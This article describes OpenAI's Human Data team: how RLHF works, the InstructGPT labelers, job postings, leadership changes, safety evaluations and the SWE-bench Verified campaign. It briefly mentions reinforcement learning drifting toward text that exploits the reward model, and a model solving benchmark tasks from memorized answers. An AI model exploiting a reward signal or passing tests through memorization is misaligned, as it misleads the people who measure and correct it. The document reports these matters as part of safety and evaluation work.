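# OpenAI's Human Data team: its origins, structure and work

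## How paid labelers became a named team

OpenAI's Human Data team turns human judgments into data for training and testing AI models. This human data includes written answers, ratings, questions set by experts and comparisons between model outputs. OpenAI pays people outside its staff, whom it calls AI trainers, to produce it. Many of them work through vendors that recruit, pay and manage them for OpenAI. The team's employees work out with researchers what data a model needs, write the instructions, check the results and deliver them.

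OpenAI has published little about its Human Data team. The public record begins with a training method and comes mostly from research papers, the credits of a technical report and scattered job postings.

### Learning from human preferences

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it produced a list of more story assignments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model further to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

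In the method's first step, labelers (the term for AI trainers in research papers) read prompts and write the responses a good assistant would give. The model then learns to imitate these responses.

Next, people compare outputs. The model produces several answers to one prompt and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. Researchers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number should be higher for the answer that people would prefer. For one pair of answers to a prompt $x$, where the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

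$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

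Each InstructGPT labeler ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same ranking resemble each other closely, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into one pool. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the loss over them.

In the last step the reward model takes the labelers' place. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Left alone, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned from demonstrations:

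$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the new model and the demonstration-trained model assign to the answer. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.02, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.09 points.

Researchers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the newest model, training a new reward model and optimizing again. Repeating it requires a steady supply of human judgments, which is a plausible reason for OpenAI to build a permanent team, though the company has not given this as its reason.

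### The InstructGPT labelers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They kept the group small so they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time.

Candidates had to pass a screening test because some of the prompts were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers labeled texts for sensitive content and ranked model outputs themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and rankings, and a score of 6 for writing. The researchers acknowledged that their final choice was subjective.

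The resulting datasets were small enough for such a group to handle. The prompts came partly from the labelers and partly from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website.

| Training data for | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
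| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers came up with fewer separate ideas than the count of 11,295 suggests, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers turned into multiple training items. The written answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) for labeler-written prompts.

Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% (±1.5 points) of comparisons. A separate group that produced no training data and took no screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. OpenAI researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as the hired labelers did. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labeled only once, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed.

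The main result was that labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt to improve its outputs. Labelers even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

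The labelers who had taught the model also graded it, which may have biased the results. The separate group of labelers partly addresses this concern, since they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same vendors, and nobody had asked the public. Of the 19 labelers who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to their labelers' preferences and, through the instructions they gave the labelers, to their own preferences. They did not claim to have captured human values in general.

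The InstructGPT paper describes the model as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. The researchers screened and trained the labelers, wrote and revised their instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The instructions told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Researchers settled such matters directly with the labelers, and the paper mentions no separate data team. This arrangement went back at least to early 2021, when OpenAI released a first InstructGPT model trained on labelers' work.

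### The name appears

The earliest known public mention of the team is in a job advertisement for a designer, OpenAI's *Product Designer, Human Data* (2023). A job board's copy is dated January 11, 2023. In it, OpenAI promised that the designer would work closely with "our Human Data team". A longer, undated copy was probably written a few weeks earlier, in December 2022, because in it OpenAI wrote that it had introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 "earlier this year" and ChatGPT "most recently". The designer would build the interfaces that "human teachers" use to give feedback to models. OpenAI explained that the job was hard because the more capable a model becomes, the more difficult it is for people to judge its work.

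Another early advertisement shows tasks moving from researchers to other staff. In *Operations Specialist, Human Data (Contingent)*, OpenAI offered temporary staff $40 to $80 an hour to check labeled data, write instructions and train AI trainers, working with vendors and researchers. The advertisement is also undated, but it probably dates from early 2023, because it mentions ChatGPT as past work and plans to bring people on "through February and March". About a year earlier, the InstructGPT researchers had said they wrote the instructions themselves.

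The credits of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, provide firmer evidence. Under reinforcement learning and alignment, they list a human data lead, two human data product managers and a human data operations manager. They also list two co-leads for data collection engineering. Researchers were still involved in data collection. Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, was credited as "IF data collection lead", where "IF" presumably stands for instruction following. The credits record people's roles on one model but don't show who reported to whom.

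Engineering seems to have become a separate group somewhat later. In another undated posting, *Engineering Manager*, OpenAI sought someone to lead a "newly formed Human Data Engineering Team" and build a data platform for the whole company. The posting's listing number on the job board is lower than those of postings from 2024, which suggests it is older.

None of these documents gives a founding date. The name was public by January 2023, and OpenAI may have used it internally well before that.

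### Changing descriptions of the remit

Most of OpenAI's postings open with a paragraph about the team. The table shows the three main versions of that paragraph and the dates between which each is known to have been in use.

| | "AI teachers" | "Custom data solutions" | "Reliable signals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team does | "empowering AI teachers to train OpenAI's models" | "creates custom data solutions that drive groundbreaking research" | "turns human feedback into reliable signals for training and evaluation" |
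| Known use | Probably early 2023 to 2024 | June 2024 to August 2026 | October 2025 to August 2026 |
| Where data come from | Expert teachers | AI trainers and synthetic sources | Data campaigns, synthetic data and signals from products |
| Partners named | None | Preparedness and Safety Systems | All research teams |

In the "AI teachers" text, OpenAI wrote that expert teachers were the key to making models as accurate and helpful as experts. OpenAI's *Expert AI Teacher (Contract)*, which survives in a copy saved in April 2024, describes the work. Specialists in fields such as law, medicine and physics were to write questions that only an expert could answer, put them to the models and evaluate the replies.

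By June 14, 2024, the date on a copy of OpenAI's *Operations Specialist, Human Data* (2024), the emphasis had shifted from the teachers to the data they deliver. The team now made data for evaluations (sets of tasks that measure what a model can do or how it behaves) as well as for training. The data covered video, audio, text and "tool actions", the steps a model takes when it operates other software. OpenAI also named two safety groups as partners: Preparedness, which tests models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, and Safety Systems, which is responsible for making deployed models safe. A transitional version, found in one copy of OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Human Data*, still describes the team as "working with AI teachers" but already names both safety groups.

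The "reliable signals" paragraph appeared by late October 2025. Job board Empllo's copy of *Research Engineer, Human Data* was 24 days old when it was saved on November 19. The same paragraph was also on OpenAI's own website in August 2026, in *Program Manager, Human Data*. It lists three kinds of work: "bespoke data campaigns, scalable synthetic data generation, and product-embedded signals". A campaign is one data collection project with its own goal, instructions, trainers and quality targets. Synthetic data are generated by a model instead of a person. OpenAI does not explain "product-embedded signals". The phrase could refer to ratings that users give to answers inside ChatGPT, but that is a guess.

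Of these, only the signals from products look new. OpenAI mentioned synthetic sources in June 2024, and its older advertisement for an engineering manager already listed data "both human-derived and synthetic" in the team's remit, so the team's work was never limited to labeling, at least on paper.

The newest text doesn't mention Preparedness and Safety Systems, but that doesn't mean the team stopped working with them. In August 2026, OpenAI's site also carried a job posting for a *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns*, which kept the "custom data solutions" paragraph and its mention of the safety partners.

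### What a job posting can show

OpenAI writes these paragraphs to attract applicants, and it reuses them. The "custom data solutions" paragraph hardly changes except for the flagship products it names as examples, which OpenAI updates as products come and go. The examples included GPT-4o in June 2024, the web-browsing agent Operator in a copy of OpenAI's *Safety Program Manager, Human Data* saved in May 2025, and GPT-5 in August 2026.

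Two copies of OpenAI's advertisement *Technical Program Manager, Human Data* describe the team differently but list almost the same duties, from agreeing a budget with researchers to reporting on quality and spending. In the copy preserved on one venture capital firm's job board, the duties follow the "AI teachers" paragraph, while in the copy on another board they follow "custom data solutions". A new description of the team is therefore weak evidence of new work. Duties are a better guide, because OpenAI has to hire someone who can perform them, but they only show what the company wanted at the time of hiring, not whether it filled the post or what the person then did.

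The dates of the postings need the most care because many postings survive only as copies on job boards. The date someone saved a copy is only the latest possible date for its text. Boards also refresh old listings. In February 2026, Built In labeled its *Research Engineer, Human Data* listing "Reposted 7 Days Ago", which doesn't show when OpenAI first advertised the job.

Product names help a little with dating a text, since it cannot be older than the products it mentions, but their absence is harder to interpret. In the Expert AI Teacher advertisement, OpenAI cited instruction-following models and web browsing as the team's past work but left out ChatGPT, which is odd for April 2024. If the company wrote that text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it is older than the designer's advertisement and is the earliest trace of the team. It may equally be a paragraph that nobody had updated.

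## Roles, leadership and ties to research and safety teams

No organization chart of the Human Data team is public, so its job postings are the best guide to who does what. Engineers build and study the systems that collect human judgments, while program managers and operations specialists run the collection campaigns. The pay ranges below exclude equity.

| Job | Main responsibility | Advertised pay | Date |
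|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Inventing and testing ways to capture human feedback | $310,000–$380,000 | October 2025 |
| Software engineer | Building systems for feedback, labeling and evaluation | $230,000–$385,000 | 2026 |
| Engineering manager | Managing engineers and technical leads | Not stated | Probably 2024 |
| Technical program manager | Planning campaigns with researchers | Not stated | About 2024 |
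| Research program manager | Planning campaigns with researchers | $239,000–$328,000 | August 2026 |
| Operations specialist | Checking data, instructing AI trainers | Not stated | June 2024 |
| Program manager | Checking data, instructing AI trainers | $207,000–$230,000 | August 2026 |

### Engineers

The research engineer's job is the closest to research. In the posting that Empllo copied, OpenAI wanted someone to find better ways of weighting explicit feedback and to "decode implicit signals from our products". The engineer would also run experiments to measure how much a feedback method improves a model. In an undated posting, *Human - AI Interaction Specialist*, OpenAI sought someone with related expertise, who would use knowledge of human cognition to design data collection experiments with research teams.

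Software engineers turn such ideas into working systems. In its job posting *Software Engineer, Research*, OpenAI asks for people who can build both the interfaces that AI trainers use and the pipelines behind them. The manager described in *Engineering Manager, Human Data* would be responsible for the whole data platform and still write code.

The number of people who do this work is unknown. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an overall technical lead for Human Data, which it called "a core part of the Research organization". Among the qualities that might help a person thrive in the role, it listed experience leading a team of 20 to 40 or more engineers, or several engineering groups at once. That figure describes the applicant's previous job, not the size of Human Data, and OpenAI may have planned to enlarge the team. A count of engineers would also leave out the program managers and operations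 staff. The posting suggests that Human Data already had several senior engineers, because the lead was to mentor "other very senior engineers".

### Program managers and operations staff

Some of the job titles in the table probably describe the same work at different times. In June 2024 OpenAI wanted operations specialists to review data with vendors, write instructions, define success and calibrate the AI trainers, which means checking and correcting their early work until their judgments match the instructions. By August 2026 it was describing program managers' duties in nearly the same words.

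The qualifications OpenAI sought had changed more than the duties. It had preferred specialists who had some teaching experience and who either knew a field such as law or medicine or spoke at least three languages. For the program manager, it asked for a year or two of relevant experience and an aptitude for working with data. An undated but otherwise almost identical copy of the program manager posting gave a lower pay range of $125,000 to $180,000. If that copy is older, as seems likely, the midpoint of the range has since risen by about 43%.

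Technical program managers planned the campaigns. Around 2024 OpenAI had a team of them "assigned to different research areas", and they sat next to the researchers they served. The postings give a reporting line only for this job. In one copy, the hire reports to "the manager of Human Data Operations", whom OpenAI calls the Head of Human Data Operations in another. OpenAI still used that title around late 2025, when it advertised a job similar to a chief of staff. The person hired would work closely with the Head of Human Data Operations, take on urgent problems for the team's leaders and negotiate deals with partners and vendors. The operations side therefore had its own head, but none of these postings gives that person's name.

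In August 2026 OpenAI advertised almost the same planning job under the title of research program manager. OpenAI still describes the job as "in the Human Data team", but its careers site lists it under Research Program Management, and the sentence about the Head of Human Data Operations is gone. OpenAI may have moved its campaign planners into a group that manages programs for all of research, or it may just have changed a label on its website, since the job category doesn't show who the hire reports to.

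The research program manager is the more senior of the two program manager roles open in 2026. OpenAI expects this person to leave daily execution to program managers and vendors, and the role's pay range starts $9,000 above the top of the program manager's range.

### Mia Glaese and the team's place in OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) introduced Mia Glaese as its head of human data at an event for AI trainers, and posted the recording on July 12, 2024. Glaese is a researcher who previously worked at Google DeepMind on pretraining, evaluation, factuality and RLHF. At OpenAI, according to the introduction, she worked on improving human data and training algorithms together. The date she took over the team is not public.

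In the credits for o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, OpenAI lists Glaese among the research contributors, under "Supporting Leadership", and again under "Safety Leadership". This was not unique to human data, since Lilian Weng, who led Safety Systems, and Aleksander Madry, who had led Preparedness, also appear on both leadership lists. OpenAI also credited Spencer Papay, a technical program manager on Glaese's team who ran data campaigns, as a research contributor alongside the researchers who used the data.

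By February 2026 Glaese was a vice president of research. In the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, she said her teams were Codex (which makes OpenAI's coding agent), human data and alignment. The podcast's written introduction lists Frontier Evals, which builds tests for the most advanced models, instead of Codex. Her own account is the better evidence, and she described Frontier Evals there as a team that hers worked with.

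Glaese's job grew again in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), which relied on reporting by Wired, said that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over for the time being. The Next Web called Glaese's role newly created, but Rafieyan's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI* (Business Insider, 2024) had already given Weng the same title.

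Other safety leaders left that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). No further change to Glaese's position is known as of early December 2026, and it is unclear whether she still runs Human Data herself or has put someone else in charge.

If Human Data still reports to her, one executive now oversees both the team that supplies data for safety tests and the teams that rely on the results. Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web reported that critics think a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Human Data's position may have changed little, because it was already part of research.

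### What the safety teams need from Human Data

In a posting that had closed by May 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Safety Program Manager within Human Data to work with Safety Systems, vendors and AI trainers. The daily tasks were much the same as any other program manager's, but OpenAI wrote that the outcome of the work "will inform deployment decisions". The posting does not give Human Data a vote on whether or how to release a model.

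OpenAI also restricted this job to "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, because the work might involve technology or technical data controlled by US export rules. One set of these rules governs military technology, and the other governs mainly civilian technology with possible military uses. OpenAI did not say what controlled material the manager might see. Tests of a model's knowledge of weapons are an obvious candidate, but this is an inference. The general program manager posting of August 2026 has no such restriction.

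At the 2024 event where OpenAI introduced Glaese, two safety leaders explained why they needed outside experts. They were thanking the trainers they depended on, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, but their examples are more informative.

Weng said that as models became more capable, ordinary crowdsourcing would no longer find their weak spots, and OpenAI's staff could not judge many of the answers themselves. Her main example was medicine. She had a young baby and would ask the model what to do about a fever, because a doctor was not always easy to reach. Many users did the same, so OpenAI needed doctors to tell it whether the answers were safe. Mental health was harder still, because professionals disagree about how a model should respond.

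Weng also wanted human data on contested topics, to learn what the public thinks and find a balanced position for the model. Although a doctor can spot a wrong dose, no expert can settle a question of values for everyone else, so OpenAI would need a broad range of people for this work more than highly qualified ones.

Evan Mays, who led technical infrastructure for Preparedness, spoke about catastrophic misuse. At the time, his team tracked four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; and models acting autonomously, for example by doing AI research on their own. It rated models from low to critical on each. For cybersecurity, the team used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a sealed-off practice computer and find hidden information. These exercises are easy to grade because finding the information proves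 success, but they are hard to set up by the hundreds or thousands, and Mays said the team could not have done it without outside software and security professionals.

### The biology study

In biology, experts took the tests instead of writing them. Mays described an experiment in which biology postdocs, doctoral students and undergraduates researched a problem related to catastrophic risk. One group had only the internet and the other also had ChatGPT, so the difference between their results would show how much the model helped. Natalie Cone, who ran OpenAI's program for its expert community, said the community had contributed to the published study.

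OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* in January 2024. The study's 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4, and graders scored their answers out of 10.

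| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI judged these gains too small to be statistically significant. But the study had only about 25 people in each arm, so it could easily have missed a modest real effect. It also tested whether people could find information, not whether they could do the laboratory work. The result applies only to GPT-4, and in July 2025 OpenAI began, as a precaution, to treat a later product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology.

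Human Data usually produces labeled datasets, but a study like this measures the experts' own performance. According to Mays, the hard part was getting busy specialists around the world to participate. Around 2024, OpenAI advertised for a program manager to recruit experts through universities and its online community, and to keep a searchable database of them.

### The boundary with Foundations

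OpenAI has at least one other data team besides Human Data. OpenAI's job listing *Program Manager, Foundations Data and Operations* describes a team that runs the company's data partnerships and its web crawler, which gathers pages from the internet. OpenAI offered $162,000 to $240,000 for the job and preferred at least eight years' experience.

Broadly, Foundations acquires existing material, while Human Data commissions new material from people, but their work overlaps. Both teams negotiate with outside suppliers and work out requirements with researchers, and OpenAI wants the Foundations manager to strengthen its "data acquisition and creation capabilities". A supplier contract therefore does not show that Human Data was involved.

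### A shared service or a part of alignment?

Human Data seems to be a branch of OpenAI's alignment work, the effort to make models do what people intend, rather than a service that collects data for any research team. Its origins suggest this, since the Alignment team hired and instructed the InstructGPT labelers. So does a 2026 software engineer posting, in which OpenAI puts the team "at the heart" of training models to reflect human preferences and seeks engineers to turn experimental alignment research into production systems.

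In a posting for an alignment role, *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI*, OpenAI called high-quality human and synthetic data "a critical component" of its approach to alignment. The posting doesn't mention the Human Data team, but several of the qualities it lists appear almost verbatim in the team's own research engineer posting of October 2025. The two groups were evidently looking for similar people, although OpenAI reuses its text so freely that the overlap is only modest evidence of a shared structure.

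Human Data's work with other teams suggests that its role went beyond alignment. Engineers hired through *Software Engineer, Human Data*, an undated OpenAI posting from the GPT-4o period, were to work with research teams "across all of OpenAI". OpenAI credited Papay with projects that gave GPT-4 its voice capabilities, which have more to do with what a model can do than with alignment. Human Data also worked with Frontier Evals on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. Glaese named human data and alignment separately when she listed her teams for Latent Space.

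On balance, Human Data looks like a shared service that has stayed close to alignment in its methods and management. The two views of the team partly overlap, because one campaign to collect human preferences can serve both a product and an alignment project. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, made the model more useful by the same process that made it follow people's intentions. How the team divides its budget and trainers when safety and product work compete for them would show which view is more accurate, but OpenAI has not published that.

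## How a data campaign runs

OpenAI has not published an account of a campaign from start to finish. This section reconstructs the usual order of work from the company's job postings, mainly those of August 2026, and a 2024 talk by Spencer Papay, the technical program manager on Mia Glaese's team. Practice may have changed between 2024 and 2026.

### From a request to instructions

A campaign starts when a researcher needs data. At the event for AI trainers that OpenAI posted in July 2024, Papay said he got "maybe four to five requests a week" for work by experts. He was estimating on the spot and didn't say how many requests became projects. Many projects had only 5 to 15 trainers. The largest was called Project Lion, and its purpose is not public.

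A research program manager then agrees with the researcher on what to collect and how to measure success. In its August 2026 posting for this job, OpenAI wanted someone who would use existing tools where possible and otherwise improvise "scrappy new solutions" while engineers built something more durable. The program manager, a separate role, writes the instructions. According to OpenAI's posting for that role, the program manager also gathers requirements and defines success, so the two jobs evidently overlap at this stage.

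Papay defined quality as "alignment to research objectives", so the standard changes with the project. If researchers want a test for future models, the best questions are ones the current model gets wrong, because a test that models already pass can't measure progress. Another project might need poetry good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. By this definition, an accurate question and answer can still be useless data, and a trainer who doesn't know what the researcher wants is unlikely to produce good work.

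### Choosing and preparing trainers

For expert projects, staff looked for people with a suitable background, and members of OpenAI's online community could also put themselves forward. Candidates answered screening questions, then took onboarding assessments that showed whether their work matched what the research team wanted. Some projects required advanced coding, and others, such as the cybersecurity exercises, ingenuity and persistence. Natalie Cone, who ran the community, told people still waiting for work that they would stay in a database until a project needed their expertise.

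New trainers attended a meeting about writing questions and submitting their hours, according to Naim Barnett, an engineer who worked as a trainer. They could also watch recorded videos and ask for help on Slack. Cone admitted that on an early project, the team had introduced one application after another in a way that was "not conducive to learning". Samar Abedrabbo, a microbiology professor and trainer, made a slide deck explaining the applications, and the team was still using the deck in 2024.

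The program manager next calibrates the trainers, but OpenAI's posting does not explain how. On the expert projects, trainers could bring questions to office hours with Papay, operations staff and researchers, or get quick feedback on Slack. Barnett also mentioned weekly sessions where experts could work at the same time. As a project ended, trainers could often ask researchers how OpenAI might use the data.

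These accounts come from an event meant to encourage trainers, and OpenAI chose the speakers. They also describe small groups of specialists, and don't show that people in large campaigns run through vendors could talk to researchers in the same way.

### The platform, review and delivery

Human Data's own engineers build the labeling tools that trainers use. According to OpenAI's 2026 advertisement for software engineers, they also work on the pipelines behind those tools and on "inference and model training stacks", the software that runs and trains models. A labeling platform probably needs to run models so that trainers can rate newly generated answers, and a direct connection to training would let researchers test new feedback sooner.

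Engineers also have to protect the data, and the research program manager helps them control who can access what. OpenAI doesn't say why, but trainers may handle unreleased models, secret test questions or, as in Project Lily, users' private conversations.

As data comes in, program managers assess it with internal tools and send feedback to the trainers. Research program managers build dashboards to track the campaign's performance. The team then delivers the data to researchers as a training dataset or an evaluation.

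Trainers can follow every instruction and still deliver data that don't improve a model. The research engineer's job, as OpenAI advertised it, therefore includes "online and offline experiments" to measure the data's effect on models. Online experiments usually compare versions of a product among real users, while offline ones use stored data or tests.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best documented campaign produced SWE-bench Verified, a coding evaluation that Human Data and Frontier Evals made together. It began as an effort to fix SWE-bench, a set of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects that academic researchers released in 2023. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a fix. The fix must pass all the hidden tests, which check that it works and hasn't broken anything else.

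OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models could work autonomously, but some of the tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

To find such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python. Its engineers first carefully labeled 50 tasks and used them to test candidates. Candidates received detailed feedback and had to pass the test to take part. The developers then screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them reviewed each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per person.

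Three reviewers scored each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an unclear problem description and tests that would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant the fault was severe. OpenAI counted only the worst of the three scores, so one severe score removed a task even if the other two reviewers saw nothing wrong. Any other major fault that a reviewer reported also disqualified the task.

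These rules removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, so they must have flagged at least 31.1% for both. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks. It kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

OpenAI accepted that it was probably discarding some good tasks to be more confident in the ones it kept. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase may have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the campaign had removed impossible tasks.

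### What the reviewers missed

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It picked 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

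OpenAI published the results that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Latent Space gave the counts for the two main faults, and the other counts follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests demanded unstated features | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
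| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A test is too narrow if it accepts only one of several good solutions. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. Another task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original developers had fixed at the same time.

The two main faults affected at least 75 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark. The audit left out the other 362 tasks, which probably have fewer faults because a model reliably passed their tests, although it could have memorized the answers.

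Three reviews per task might seem enough to prevent this. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 20% of flawed tasks, an invented figure. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that all three overlook the same flaw is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. The 2024 campaign rejected about 1,160 tasks. Even if every one of them was flawed, only about nine other flawed tasks should have slipped through, far fewer than the 75 that the audit found.

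Either the reviewers missed much more than 20% of flaws, or they tended to miss the same ones. If their errors were independent, each reviewer would have had to miss at least about 40% to let this many through. But if all three overlook the same fifth of flaws, 20% survive instead of 0.8%, and adding a fourth reviewer who also overlooks them doesn't help.

Reviewers probably missed flaws partly because they shared blind spots. In 2024 the best coding agent solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so reviewers had few strong solutions to compare with the tests. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on Frontier Evals, told Latent Space that flaws are much easier to find by looking at a very capable agent's best attempt, which she believed the 2026 reviewers could do. Glaese thought "maybe we should have done more" reviews. That would have caught some flaws, though showing reviewers better attempts might have been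 more effective.

The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or answers during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly named the later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and in February 2026 recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI.

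### Models as helpers

In the audit, people used o3's failures to decide where to look. OpenAI gave models a larger role in checking for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 spent 15 turns trying to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model assessed how much that model had revealed, and in the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away itself. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

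Using models this way saves human effort but can distort the data. At the 2024 event, the psychiatrist and AI trainer Declan Grabb warned that using a language model to write test questions for a language model introduces bias. The same problem arises when trainers have a chatbot do their work without disclosing it, and some contractors have lost their jobs for using AI.

Human Data also worked with Frontier Evals to build GDPval, an evaluation of professional work. Watkins said Human Data hired many members of the professions involved to create tasks, write model solutions and help draft grading guides. OpenAI called this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Human Data also generates synthetic data at scale, though OpenAI hasn't said how it decides when a model can replace a person.

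### Project Lily

Papay's experts often wrote new questions for models, while contractors on Project Lily read what ChatGPT users had already written. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, describes the work using leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for the project.

A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. The reviewer summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies from ChatGPT. Writing the summary first probably helps, because people who understand a request differently will disagree about which reply is best.

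One guide calls for accurate help in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Reviewers also look for flattery, condescension and replies in which ChatGPT pretends to have human experiences, for example by talking as if it were a chef. Tech Times UK's summary of the report, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), says reviewers earned more than $50 an hour and did not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. One reviewer complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another. If so, some ratings may depend more on the rules in force at the time than on the quality of the replies.

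OpenAI could use ratings of several replies to the same prompt to train a reward model, as it did with InstructGPT, whose labelers ranked answers to customers' prompts. It could also use the ratings to measure how well ChatGPT is doing.

Cox described this work without naming the Human Data team, and Tech Times UK did not name it either, so any link between the team and Project Lily is an inference. The inference is reasonable because collecting human feedback for training and evaluation is the team's job, but another OpenAI team could be running the project.

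### Privacy in Project Lily

Reviewers do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary above the prompt of what the user has asked ChatGPT to do before, which can include where the person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share their messages.

OpenAI told 404 Media that conversations first pass through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information. OpenAI has released the model for others to use and admits that it can miss unusual identifiers or ambiguous references, especially in short texts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tackles a bad habit people have when interacting with AI* reports that, in a benchmark, the filter caught about 98% of the personal information, and about 94% of what it flagged was personal. Those figures may not hold for Project Lily, because OpenAI uses an adapted version for its own work, according to Bloomberg Tax's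 *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*. The contractors' instructions tell them to report tasks containing personal information, so OpenAI evidently expects some to get through.

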